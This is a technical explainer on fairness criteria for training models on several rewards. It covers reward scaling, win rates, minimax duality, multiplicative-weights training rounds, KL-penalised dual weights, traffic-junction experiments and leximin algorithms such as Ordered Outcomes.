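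He and colleagues attribute GDPO's weakness to standardisation, which can amplify noise. Once a model has almost mastered a reward, the remaining differences between answers are mostly noise, and standardisation makes them about as large as real differences on another reward. In their example with four answers, fluctuations of 0.05 become 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real success on the other reward. Their method, SAW, therefore weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. This ratio doesn't depend on the reward's unit, but it changes if the zero point moves. For rewards that can be negative, they first subtract the lowest possible value, and for learned rewards without a known minimum they suggest subtracting the lowest value in the batch.

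GDPO can't supply the common scale that maximin needs. It subtracts the group mean from each objective's scores, so every objective averages zero over the group, however good or bad the policy is, and all objectives tie. Developers would have to find the lowest objective on a fixed scale and use GDPO only for the training step that follows. Even then, GDPO in effect replaces the weight w_i with w_i/s_i(q), which varies from prompt to prompt, so the run doesn't maximise exactly the weighted sum they chose.

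Another remedy fixes the zero and the unit together. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, rescale each person's values so that their worst possible policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. Comparing these scores across people assumes that everyone gains equally from moving from their worst policy to their best. In an example from Zhong and colleagues that already fits this scale, one group values alternatives A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1, and maximin selects B as the compromise.

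Adding an alternative D that the first group values at 0 and the second at −3 changes the second group's rescaled values for A, B and C to 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Maximin then selects A, whose lowest value is 0.75, over B, whose lowest is 0.5. Nobody would choose D, but adding it changes the choice between A and B, which violates the independence condition that d'Aspremont and Gevers impose. A language model can always produce something worse, so its worst possible policy is an unreliable zero point for the scale.

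### Win rates and ranks

Developers can compare quantiles instead of score levels. An answer's quantile is the share of reference answers to the same prompt that score lower. Quantiles depend only on how the answers rank, so they stay the same under any increasing transformation of the reward, even a different one for each objective. Their averages also stay the same, because rewards are converted to quantiles before averaging. Comparing objectives this way assumes that equal quantiles are equally good. If almost all the reference answers are harmless, the 10th percentile for harmlessness may be acceptable, while the 10th percentile for helpfulness may be useless.

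A win rate is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from a reference policy, so 50% means the policy is no better than the reference. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the answers to a prompt by their win rate against a randomly drawn candidate, which is the ranking given by a voting method called the Borda rule. But differences in score are not proportional to differences in win rate. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat a reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their win rates differ by less than one percentage point, but their scores differ by 2.3 points, enough to multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten at β = 1.

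Applying maximin to win rates assumes that equal win rates mean equal satisfaction. This assumption can fail when members of a group disagree with each other. If 55% of a group want long answers, 45% want short ones and nothing else matters to them, no policy can win more than 55% of comparisons against a reference that always gives short answers. A more united group might reach 95%. The divided group is then likely to keep the lowest win rate even when the policy can do no more for it. Leximin would at least go on to raise the other group's win rate.

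Pooled comparisons can't show whether annotators are divided. A 50% result can mean that everyone is indifferent between two answers, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to tell which answer an egalitarian rule should prefer, but two can be enough under mild assumptions about how preferences vary.

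Alamdari and colleagues rank whole policies instead of answers. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible frequency tables form a geometric body, and a policy's rank for a person is the share of the body's volume made up of policies worse for that person. Adding a constant to someone's reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change these ranks. One of their rules, quantile fairness, applies maximin to the ranks. The algorithm uses a linear program to check whether some policy reaches a target rank for everyone, then raises or lowers the target until it finds the highest feasible one.

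Suppose a prompt has one formal answer and two casual ones. Person 1 wants the formal answer, and person 2 is happy with either casual one. Measured by volume, a policy that gives the formal answer with probability p beats a fraction 1 − (1 − p)² of all policies for person 1 and (1 − p)² for person 2. At p = 0.5 these ranks are 75% and 25%, because most policies give the formal answer less than half the time. The ranks are equal when p is about 0.29, and quantile fairness selects that policy. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, maximin would select p = 0.5.

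Quantile fairness would too if we counted the two casual answers as one. The result depends on how many versions of an answer we list, even if they differ by only a word. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem with Bradley-Terry rewards, which can change when we add near-copies of an answer to the comparison set.

For a language model, most of the volume would consist of policies that write random text. Any fluent policy would then rank near the top for everyone, and the ranks would hardly distinguish between serious candidates. Developers could compare policies with a sample of plausible ones instead, but they would have to justify the sample.

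### The lowest average or the average lowest score

Even with a common scale, developers have to decide where to take the minimum. As the earlier example of answers with rewards (10, 0) and (0, 10) showed, the minimum of the averages can be well above the average of the minimums. Between these two, developers can average over the answers to each prompt, take the minimum for that prompt, and then average over prompts. For any policy,

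min_i E_q E_y[r_i] ≥ E_q[min_i E_y[r_i]] ≥ E_q E_y[min_i r_i],

where E_q is the average over prompts and E_y the average over the policy's answers to a prompt. The earlier the minimum comes, the fewer chances a high score has to make up for a low one elsewhere.

| Policy | Minimum over averages | Minimum per prompt | Minimum per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
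| (1, 0) on half the prompts and (0, 1) on the others | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) every time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A weighted sum gives the same value at all three levels, so the choice of level matters only for nonlinear rules. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that researchers in its field usually average first and then apply the rule, while game theorists usually apply the rule to each outcome before averaging.

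Whether to combine scores within each episode or after averaging over episodes depends on whether a good result in one episode can make up for a bad result in another. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 1.5 times as much as another on both objectives but has a combined score of zero in every episode. That policy is better if results accumulate over many episodes, but worse if each episode serves a different user. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average speed and power use with a patient who undergoes a treatment only once.

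The minimum over averages usually suits fairness between groups who use a model regularly. Each group's average should cover the prompts its own members write. A minimum per prompt is better when each topic matters separately, for example if developers don't want a model to favour one group on every immigration question and make up for it on tax questions. A minimum per response suits qualities that a single answer has to combine, such as accuracy and safety in medical advice.

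For a minimum over averages, the arbitrary shifts C(q) add up to one unknown constant per objective, but a minimum per prompt or per response needs a separate baseline for each objective on every prompt, because each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. A minimum per prompt also requires many sampled answers. With two samples per prompt, the coin-toss policy in the table would appear to score 0.25 on average instead of 0.5, and with eight samples about 0.36. With one sample, the calculation is the same as a minimum per response.

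Average scores can't show whether a policy does well on each response. A policy that scores (0.5, 0.5) every time has the same averages as the first two policies in the table. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) makes the same point about agents that play games under ethical constraints, where good episodes can offset bad ones in the average. Developers who care about individual responses therefore have to record the lowest score of each response during evaluation.

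Some problems need several levels at once. Mertens and colleagues imagine a company that assigns three employees to tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose can injure someone within a day, while smaller doses do harm over a month or years, so a schedule that limits one kind of exposure may not limit the others. They argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. For a language model, developers can partly address this by building the requirements for single answers into the rewards. For example, each group's reward could be zero for an unsafe answer, and maximin could then compare the groups' averages.

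## How does maximin training reduce to training on one reward?

Developers can do maximin training through a series of ordinary training runs, each using a weighted sum of the rewards, if they change the weights between runs. Scoring each answer by its lowest reward doesn't achieve maximin, because maximin compares a policy's average rewards. The reasoning comes from zero-sum games. Here, one player chooses a policy π to make the weighted sum high, and the other chooses weights to make it low.

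### Swapping the two players

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Under maximin, the policy player moves first, and the weight player responds by putting all the weight on the lowest objective. The minimax theorem, due to the mathematician John von Neumann, implies that the players can swap places:

max_π min_i f_i(π) = min_w max_π Σ_i w_i f_i(π).

On the right-hand side the weights come first, which leaves an ordinary training problem with the single reward Σ_i w_i r_i.

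The right-hand side can never be smaller than the left. For any weights, the best weighted sum is at least as large as the maximin policy's weighted sum, which is at least as large as that policy's lowest objective value. A training run that maximizes the weighted sum exactly therefore also gives developers an upper limit on the maximin value. If the best weighted sum is 6 for some choice of weights, no policy can score above 6 on every objective.

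The other direction requires the set of achievable objective vectors to be convex. Let V be the maximin value. No policy scores above V on every objective, so the achievable set doesn't overlap the region where every value exceeds V. Both sets are convex, so a flat boundary separates them (a line for two objectives, a plane for three). The direction perpendicular to this boundary gives the weights. They can't be negative, because every objective can increase without limit in the region above V. With these weights, no policy has a weighted sum above V, so the right-hand side is at most V.

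Mixing policies makes the achievable set convex. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Without mixing, the highest minimum reward is 1, from the third action. But for any weights, one of the first two actions has a weighted sum of at least 1.5, so the two sides of the equation differ. Choosing between the first two actions by a fair coin toss gives average rewards of (1.5, 1.5), and both sides then equal 1.5.

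For a language model, the draw has to happen once per answer, because averaging two models' next-token probabilities gives a different policy. If one model always writes "yes yes" and the other always writes "no no", the averaged model writes "yes no" a quarter of the time.

### Why one set of weights can fail

In the three-action example, the weight player's best choice is equal weights, which limit the best weighted sum to 1.5. Training once on those weights may not produce the even mixture of the first two actions, because both actions and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 1.5, and an ordinary solver could return any of them. If it returns the first action, the lowest objective value is 0, which is worse than the 1 that the third action guarantees. Any other weights also select the first or second action.

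The maximin policy maximises the weighted sum at the worst weights, but much worse policies can too. Training on those weights therefore recovers the maximin value but not necessarily the maximin policy. Mixing policies can't raise the weighted sum above that of the best single policy, so a single policy is always among the best responses. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) relies on this fact to use a standard single-objective algorithm for each choice of weights in a warehouse problem. When the maximin policy is a mixture, a separate step has to produce it.

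### Training in rounds

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) analyse a simple rule for playing a zero-sum game repeatedly. Applied to maximin, the rule works as follows.

1. Apply one common shift and multiplier to all objectives so that their values lie between 0 and 1, and start with equal weights.
2. Train a policy π_t on the reward Σ_i w_i r_i.
3. Measure the policy's average on each objective.
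4. Multiply each weight w_i by c^(f_i(π_t)), where c is a number slightly below 1, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. After T rounds, return the mixture π̄ that draws each of the T policies with equal probability.

Every weight shrinks in step 4, but the weights of lagging objectives shrink least, so their share of the total rises. If c is 0.9, both weights are 0.5, and the policy scores 0.8 and 0.3, the new shares are about 0.487 and 0.513. The update needs only the latest policy's objective values. Freund and Schapire derive boosting from the same rule, with weights on training examples instead of objectives, so that examples earlier classifiers got wrong gain weight.

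To see what the procedure guarantees, look at the weight player first. With n objectives and c = 1/(1 + √(2 log n / T)), where log is the natural logarithm, Freund and Schapire prove that the weight player does almost as well as with the best fixed weights in hindsight. Those weights fall entirely on the objective with the lowest average over all rounds, which is the mixture's lowest objective. Hence

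(1/T) Σ_t Σ_i w_{t,i} f_i(π_t) ≤ min_i f_i(π̄) + Δ, with Δ = √(2 log n / T) + (log n)/T.

The term Δ is the regret, the price of not knowing the best weights in advance. Now look at the policy player. If each run comes within ε of the best weighted sum, its weighted sum is at least V − ε, because the best weighted sum is never below V. The left-hand side is an average of such sums, so it is also at least V − ε. Putting the two together gives

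min_i f_i(π̄) ≥ V − ε − Δ.

Freund and Schapire assume that the policy player responds perfectly. An imperfect response lowers the guarantee by ε. The errors don't build up from round to round, and only their average across runs affects the guarantee. If the solver also has a multiplicative error α, the same argument gives a guarantee of αV − ε − Δ. If every average measured in step 3 is off by at most 0.01, the guarantee falls by at most 0.02.

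Bringing Δ down to 0.05 takes, in the worst case, 582 rounds with two objectives and about 1,930 with ten. Few developers could afford hundreds of full training runs on a large language model. Fewer rounds may be enough, and developers can shorten each run by starting from the previous policy or by updating the weights after a short stretch of training. The proof then applies only if each shortened run still comes within ε of the best weighted sum for its weights.

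### Why the last policy isn't enough

Suppose the solver in the three-action example breaks ties in favour of the first action. In round 1 it returns the first action, which scores 0 on objective 2. The weight of objective 1 then shrinks, so the solver returns the second action in round 2. This makes the weights equal again, and the cycle restarts. After any even number of rounds, the mixture averages (1.5, 1.5), which is exactly optimal, but every individual policy in it, including the last, has a lowest value of 0.

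More rounds don't help the last policy, because the regret bound limits only the total regret over all rounds. Averaging the weights instead of the policies doesn't help either, because the average approaches the worst weights, and a new run on those can return the first or the second action again. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for language models that must meet safety constraints. Methods that alternate between updating the model and the weights need not converge, even when the underlying problem is convex.

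Developers who use the averaged guarantee must therefore keep all T policies and pick one at random for each answer, or train a new model to imitate the mixture's answers. The new model would have the same average rewards if it imitated the mixture perfectly, which is possible in principle because the mixture is a probability distribution over answers, but any imperfection in the imitation would add error.

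### Adding the KL penalty

A KL penalty removes the ties. Take a single prompt, write r_w for the weighted reward Σ_i w_i r_i, and let Z be the average of exp(r_w/β) over the reference model's answers. The best policy then has the form given earlier, π_w(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) · exp(r_w/β) / Z. Substituting it into the definition of KL gives, for every policy π,

E_π[r_w] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_w).

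The last term is never negative and equals zero only when π is π_w. The best penalised score is therefore β log Z, and π_w alone achieves it. Averaging over prompts q gives the dual function

D(w) = β · E_q log E_y exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(q, y) / β),

with the answers y drawn from the reference model. For any fixed policy, the penalised score is a linear function of the weights. D(w) is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex. The players can still swap places, because a mixture's KL penalty is never larger than the average of its members' penalties. The smallest value of D over all weights is thus the best penalised maximin value, and the policy π_w at the minimising weights is the maximin policy. If developers know those weights, one training run is enough.

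D depends only on the reference model's answers and their rewards, so developers can look for the weights before they train anything. Huang and colleagues did this for a related problem, making a model as helpful as possible while its average safety score exceeds the reference model's by a set margin. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them, and minimised the dual function on the stored scores. Then they trained the model once with the resulting weight on safety. The safety gains they predicted from the stored scores closely matched those they measured after training. Each model took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

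Estimating D from stored answers can be inaccurate when β is small. Suppose the reference model gives one kind of answer once in 10,000 times, and that answer scores one point more than the rest. At β = 0.1, the value Huang and colleagues used in this experiment, its probability relative to the others rises by a factor of about 22,000, so the best policy would give it about 69% of the time. A sample of 128 answers has about a 1.3% chance of containing it, so the estimate of D, and the weights computed from it, would usually miss the kind of answer the best policy gives most often.

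A small β also makes the policy sensitive to the weights. If two equally likely answers have rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), the worst weights are equal. If developers use 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the policy gives the first answer 52% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, this weight error of 0.05 leaves the second objective with an average reward of almost zero.

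### Do the worst weights fall on one reward?

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues apply their approach to MaxMin-RLHF, the maximin method for groups of users. They set up the problem correctly, with a minimum over all weights that add up to 1, but then state without proof that it "admits a singleton solution", meaning that the worst weights always put all the weight on a single reward model. If so, developers could calculate D for each reward model separately and train on the one with the lowest result. Huang and colleagues leave this method to future work.

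The two-answer example is a counterexample. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, D(w) = log[(exp(w_1) + exp(w_2))/2].

| Weights | D(w) | Chance of each answer under π_w | Lowest average minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.62 | 73% and 27% | 0.16 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.53 | 62% and 38% | 0.35 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 50% and 50% | 0.50 |

By symmetry, (0, 1) also gives 0.62. The minimum of D is 0.50, at equal weights. The proposed shortcut would train on only one of the two rewards. The resulting policy has a penalised maximin value of 0.16, lower than the reference model's 0.50 before any training.

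The mistake may come from confusing the order in which the policy and the weights are chosen. Once a policy is fixed, putting all the weight on its lowest-scoring objective is always a best response. But when the weights are chosen first, the policy adapts to them, and concentrating the weight on one objective can lead to a policy that neglects the others. A convex function such as D can also have its minimum anywhere in the set of weights, not just at a corner.

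Maximin training does reduce to training on one reward in some cases. If w_i rises slightly, D changes at the rate f_i(π_w), the average score of the current best policy on objective i. All the weight belongs on reward k exactly when a policy trained on reward k alone scores no higher on objective k than on any other. This happens, for example, if every answer's helpfulness score is lower than every answer's harmlessness score, whether because helpfulness is harder or because the harmlessness scale starts at a higher number. When objectives conflict and have similar ranges, training on one alone usually leaves another with a lower score, so the worst weights are spread over several rewards.

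The error doesn't affect the paper's main results, which concern safety constraints. Developers can easily repair it by minimising D over all possible weights, which is still a convex problem with only n variables, and then training once.

### Reinforcement learning with many steps

Reinforcement learning often involves long sequences of actions, where each action affects which situations come next. In these cases, a policy's average score is not a concave function of its action probabilities. So the minimax theorem doesn't apply directly to those probabilities, as Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*.

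Park and colleagues avoid the difficulty by describing a policy through its action frequencies, as Alamdari and colleagues do, with later steps counting less. Every objective is a linear function of these frequencies. The frequencies must also satisfy linear balance equations, in which the visits to each situation equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere, so maximin becomes a linear programme. The dual problem is to find the weights that minimise the best value a policy can achieve on the weighted reward. Park and colleagues prove that this best value is convex in the weights.

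They use the three-action example to show that the dual may not identify the right policy, and they fix this with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices. The bonus acts like a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. With a bonus of strength τ, the policy takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2τ))). This probability is 38% at τ = 1 and 49.8% at τ = 0.1, close to the ideal 50%.

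Solving the linear programme requires full knowledge of the rewards and of how actions change the situation. The learning algorithm does not need this knowledge. It perturbs the current weights at random about 20 times, copies the neural network for each new set of weights, and trains each copy for one step. It then fits a linear regression to the copies' estimated values to find the direction in which the best weighted value falls, and moves the weights that way before updating the main network.

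One of their tests is a maze with four rooms, one item of type 1 and three items of type 2. The algorithm collected on average 0.96 items of type 1 and 2.88 of type 2, compared with 0.76 and 2.56 for training on the average reward. This is weak evidence for maximin as a rule, because the objectives don't conflict. An agent can collect all four items, and a perfect solver would do so with any positive weights, so the gap reflects how well each method learned.

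A simulated road junction is a better test, since a green light for one road means a red light for another. Each of the four objectives is the negative of the waiting time on one road. More cars arrive from the north and south. The lowest objective value was −1,455 for the new algorithm, −2,397 for training on the average reward, and −1,837 for a method that takes the minimum within each episode before averaging. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues kept the weights equal and changed nothing else, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened.

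In the later paper, which shares several authors with the first, Byeon and colleagues replace the copies and the regression with an update close to multiplicative weights. Their algorithm, ERAM, adjusts the weights after each policy update, using only the current policy's objective values. An entropy bonus keeps all the weight from jumping to a single objective. A variant called ARAM shifts weight towards objectives whose rewards move together with the lowest one. The table gives the lowest objective value in three traffic tests. The number in each test's name is the number of objectives, and "Asym" means uneven traffic.

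| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| All weight on the current lowest objective (GGF-PPO) | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| Minimum within each episode (GGF-DQN) | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Average reward | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

The 2024 algorithm does worse than training on the minimum within each episode in both uneven tests, even though only the 2024 algorithm targets the right quantity. It seems that how well a method trains can matter more than which version of the minimum it targets. The fairest test of the new weight update is to compare ERAM with GGF-PPO, because both train the policy with PPO. ERAM's lowest value is 20% to 22% closer to zero than GGF-PPO's in all three tests. ERAM was also about three times as fast as the 2024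 algorithm (111 minutes against 346 in Base-4) and needed about a twentieth of the network parameters.

Byeon and colleagues also prove that ERAM's latest policy converges, with no averaging, in problems small enough to list every situation and action. The theorem has a demanding condition. For n objectives, rewards between −R and R, A possible actions and a discount factor γ (how much a reward counts relative to one a step earlier), the strength τ_w of the entropy bonus for the weights must satisfy

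τ_w ≥ 12n(R + τ log A)² / (τ(1 − γ)⁴).

At convergence, each weight is proportional to exp(−f_i/τ_w), so a large τ_w makes the weights nearly equal. Even in the most favourable case, with two objectives, two actions and γ close to zero, the theorem's condition keeps the two weights within about 3% of each other. The theorem therefore covers a rule close to the plain sum. Maximin needs a small τ_w, which the theorem does not cover, so the evidence that the last policy is good enough has to come from experiments. In three small random problems, ERAM settled near the best value while the 2024 algorithm kept oscillating.

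## How is leximin computed one level at a time?

Leximin maximizes the lowest objective value, as maximin does, then the second lowest, and so on. The obvious approach is to solve a maximin problem, add a constraint that preserves the value reached, and solve another maximin problem for the objectives that can still improve.

### Raising all objectives until some get stuck

In the earlier network example, connections A and B share a link with a capacity of 2, and B and C share a link with a capacity of 10. The saturation method, also known as progressive filling, starts all three connections at zero and raises them together. When each reaches 1, the first link is full, so neither A nor B can gain without taking from the other. The method freezes both at 1 and keeps raising C until the second link is full, which happens when C reaches 9. The result, 1, 1 and 9, is the leximin solution.

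Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2004), in *Telecommunications Network Design and Max-Min Optimization Problem*, set out the general procedure.

1. Find the largest value z that all unfrozen objectives can reach together, while every frozen objective keeps at least its frozen value.
2. Test each unfrozen objective that is now exactly at z. Maximise it alone, while the other unfrozen objectives stay at z or above and the frozen ones keep their values.
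3. If the objective can't rise above z, freeze it there.
4. Repeat until every objective is frozen.

They applied a version of the method to a network of 16 nodes with a connection between every pair, 120 in all. The first round froze 63 connections at 5.286 units of bandwidth each. The whole network took 12 rounds, and the last connection to freeze got 82.145. The number of rounds can therefore be much smaller than the number of objectives. The tests add computation, though. If each round freezes only one of ten objectives, the procedure may need to solve 10 maximin problems and run 55 tests.

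The weights from the maximin game can replace the tests. At the worst weights, no policy has a weighted sum above the maximin value V. A maximin policy scores at least V on every objective, so if it scored more than V on an objective with positive weight, its weighted sum would exceed V. Every objective with positive weight is therefore stuck. An objective with zero weight may also be stuck. For example, if two objectives always have equal values, the worst weights may put everything on one of them, and the procedure then identifies the other as stuck in the next round. Ogryczak and colleagues' version with weights solves at most one maximin problem per objective, but it relies on exact weights. The multiplicative update described earlier never brings a weight all the way to zero, so developers who used it would have to guess which small weights would be zero in the exact solution.

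### When no objective freezes

Each test checks whether one unfrozen objective can rise above z, but the next round has to raise all of them together. If each can rise above z in its own test, an even mixture of the policies from those tests raises all of them above z.

Without mixing, the method can stall even with an exact solver. In an example from Ogryczak and colleagues, the only options have values (1, 3) and (2, 1), so both have a lowest value of 1. Neither objective freezes, because objective 1 can rise to 2 and objective 2 can rise to 3. But no option raises both above 1, so the next round repeats the same problem with the same result, although leximin selects (1, 3). If mixing is allowed, drawing the first option a third of the time gives 5/3 on average for both objectives, and both then freeze.

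An inexact solver can cause the same stall even when mixing is allowed. Hartman and colleagues (2023) use a problem whose two objectives are non-negative numbers, x_1 and x_2, with a sum of at most 1. The leximin solution is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the solver returns 0.49 as the largest value both can reach. The test for objective 1 then requires x_2 to be at least 0.49, which lets x_1 rise to 0.51. Because x_1 can exceed 0.49, objective 1 doesn't freeze, and by symmetry neither does objective 2. The next round starts from the same position, and the method may never finish. A more accurate solver wouldn't help unless it were exact, because if it returned 0.4999, each objective could still rise to 0.5001.

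Hartman and colleagues warn that one natural fix, freezing any objective that can rise only slightly, doesn't guarantee a good approximation. It is also hard to know what "slightly" should mean. If the constraint is changed to 100x_1 + x_2 ≤ 101, the exact solution becomes (1, 1), and neither objective can rise without lowering the other. But if the solver returns 0.99 instead of 1 for the minimum, objective 2 can rise from 0.99 to 2, because lowering x_1 by 0.01 lets x_2 rise by 1. The tolerance would have to be at least 1.01 to freeze objective 2, about a hundred times the solver's error. Developers who don't know how steeply their objectives trade off against each other have no good way to set the tolerance.

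### Ordered Outcomes

Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2006), in *On Direct Methods for Lexicographic Min-Max Optimization*, avoid having to decide which objectives are stuck. Their Ordered Outcomes algorithm, which they state for minimisation, has one step per objective. For maximisation, step t makes the t-th smallest value as large as possible, whichever objective it belongs to, while the smaller values stay at least as high as the levels reached in earlier steps. If z_1 to z_(t−1) are those levels, step t solves this programme, which Hartman and colleagues call P1:

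maximise z_t over the available solutions x, subject to
σ_ℓ(x) ≥ z_ℓ for every ℓ < t, and
σ_t(x) ≥ z_t.

The algorithm stops after n steps, however inaccurate the solver is. In the 0.49 example, step 1 sets z_1 = 0.49. Step 2 maximizes the second-smallest value while keeping the smallest at 0.49 or above. An exact solution gives 0.51 and 0.49, and the algorithm ends. It also handles the options (1, 3) and (2, 1) without mixing, because step 2 compares their second-smallest values, 3 and 2.

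Abernethy and colleagues analyse a close variant that takes its constraints from the previous solution's sorted values. They prove that when every step is solved exactly, the variant's possible outputs are exactly the leximin-optimal solutions. They also note that the sorting in the constraints can make each step hard to solve.

### Why sums work better than single values

Constraints on sorted objective values can make the set of allowed policies non-convex. Suppose a constraint requires the second-smallest of two objective values to be at least 4. Policies with values (4, 0) and (0, 4) both satisfy it, but an even mixture of them has values (2, 2) and doesn't. The argument that let us swap the order of the players in the maximin game requires a convex set, so it no longer applies.

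The sum of the t smallest values is easier to handle. Call it

S_t(x) = σ_1(x) + … + σ_t(x).

S_t can be computed by adding up the values in every possible set of t objectives and taking the smallest total. Each total is linear in the objective values, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture's S_t is at least the average of its members' S_t. If two policies meet a requirement of the form S_t(x) ≥ C, then every mixture of them does too. In the example, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all have S_2 = 4.

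Replacing single values with sums doesn't change the leximin solution. In step 1 the two are identical, since S_1 is the smallest value. In step 2, the algorithm maximises S_2(x) − z_1 while keeping the smallest value at z_1 or above. The smallest value can't exceed z_1, which is already its maximum, so it equals z_1 and S_2(x) − z_1 equals σ_2(x). The same reasoning applies at every later step.

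*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) uses the same idea for lexifairness, which is leximin applied to the error rates of demographic groups. Because lower errors are better, its constraints limit the sum of any k groups' errors. The paper notes that a limit on the k-th highest error alone is not convex, but becomes convex once the higher errors are held at their best possible values. The reason is the same as in step 2. When the sum of the higher errors is fixed, the k-th highest error equals the sum of the k highest errors, which is convex, minus a constant.

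That repair fails when the earlier steps are inexact. For example, among mixtures of (4, 0) and (0, 4), the highest possible lowest value is 2, but step 1 might return only 1.9. Requiring the smallest value to be at least 1.9 and the second-smallest to be at least 2.05 then allows (1.95, 2.05) and (2.05, 1.95) but not their even mixture, (2, 2), so the allowed set is not convex. Constraints on sums remain convex whether or not the earlier steps are exact.

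### From exponentially many constraints to a few hundred

Hartman and colleagues' second programme, P2, writes out the requirement on sums for every set of objectives:

maximise z_t over the available solutions x, subject to
Σ_(i in F) f_i(x) ≥ z_1 + … + z_|F| for every set F of 1 to t objectives,

where |F| is the number of objectives in F. If the set with the lowest total meets the requirement, so does every other set of the same size. Nothing in P2 has to be sorted, and every constraint is linear in the objective values.

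The trouble is the number of sets. At the last step there are 2^n − 1 of them, which is 1,023 for ten objectives and 524,287 for the 19 qualities in the system that Vamplew and colleagues mention. The third programme, P3, replaces the sets with extra variables. For each level ℓ it introduces a threshold y_ℓ, and for each objective j a shortfall m_(ℓ,j) below that threshold:

maximise z_t over x and the extra variables, subject to, for every ℓ ≤ t,
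ℓ·y_ℓ − (m_(ℓ,1) + … + m_(ℓ,n)) ≥ z_1 + … + z_ℓ, and
m_(ℓ,j) ≥ y_ℓ − f_j(x) and m_(ℓ,j) ≥ 0 for every objective j.

To see why this works, take option a from the earlier example, with values (3, 5, 5), and let ℓ = 2. With a threshold of 5, only objective 1 falls short, by 2, so the left-hand side is 2 × 5 − 2 = 8, the sum of the two smallest values. A threshold of 4 gives 8 − 1 = 7, and a threshold of 6 gives 12 − (3 + 1 + 1) = 7. The left-hand side is always largest when the threshold is the ℓ-th smallest value, where it equals S_ℓ(x). The solver chooses the threshold, so a solution can meet the constraint exactly when S_ℓ(x) is large enough. Ogryczak and colleagues derive the formula from the duality theory of linear programming.

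At the last step, P3 has n² + n extra variables, n² inequalities that define shortfalls, one constraint on each level's sum, and the requirement that no shortfall be negative. For 19 objectives, there are 380 extra variables and 361 shortfall inequalities. If the objectives are linear in the policy's action frequencies, as in Park and colleagues' setting, P3 is an ordinary linear programme. P1 can also be written directly, using 0-1 variables that each mark an objective allowed to fall below the threshold. Śliwiński (2024), in *Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization*, reports that the version with sums performed much better in earlier experiments.

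P2 and P3 are equivalent for any levels z_1 to z_(t−1) because they allow the same solutions. P1 gives the same result as they do if every step is exact, but it can differ if an earlier step fell short. Suppose step 1 returned 2 when 3 was possible, and step 2 chooses between (2, 5.5) and (3, 5). P1 compares only the second-smallest values and selects (2, 5.5). P2 compares the sums of the two values after subtracting the 2 from step 1. It selects (3, 5), since 8 − 2 = 6 is larger than 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, because the extra point on the smallest value counts towards the sum. Earlier errors therefore affect P1 and P2 differently, although Hartman and colleagues prove a guarantee for both.

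### The three options again

The algorithm with sums runs as follows for the options a = (3, 5, 5), b = (3, 3, 9) and c = (2, 9, 9).

| Step | Quantity to maximise | a | b | c | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S_1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | z_1 = 3 |
| 2 | S_2 − 3 | 5 | 3 | ruled out | z_2 = 5 |
| 3 | S_3 − 8 | 5 | ruled out | ruled out | z_3 = 5 |

Step 2 rules out c because its smallest value is below 3. Step 3 also rules out b, whose two smallest values add up to 6, less than the required 8. The two smallest values of c add up to 11, which is enough, but c stays excluded because the constraint from step 1 still applies. The levels 3, 5 and 5 are the sorted values of option a, which remains the leximin solution when mixing is allowed, as shown earlier.

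### What each step means for training

Suppose these three objectives are the average satisfaction of three groups of users. Developers would then need three training runs.

1. The first run is ordinary maximin training. Its best policy gives the worst-off group an average of 3.
2. The second run maximises the sum of the two lowest group averages, while no group falls below 3. It reaches a sum of 8.
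3. The third run maximises the total over all three groups, while no group falls below 3 and no two groups together fall below 8.

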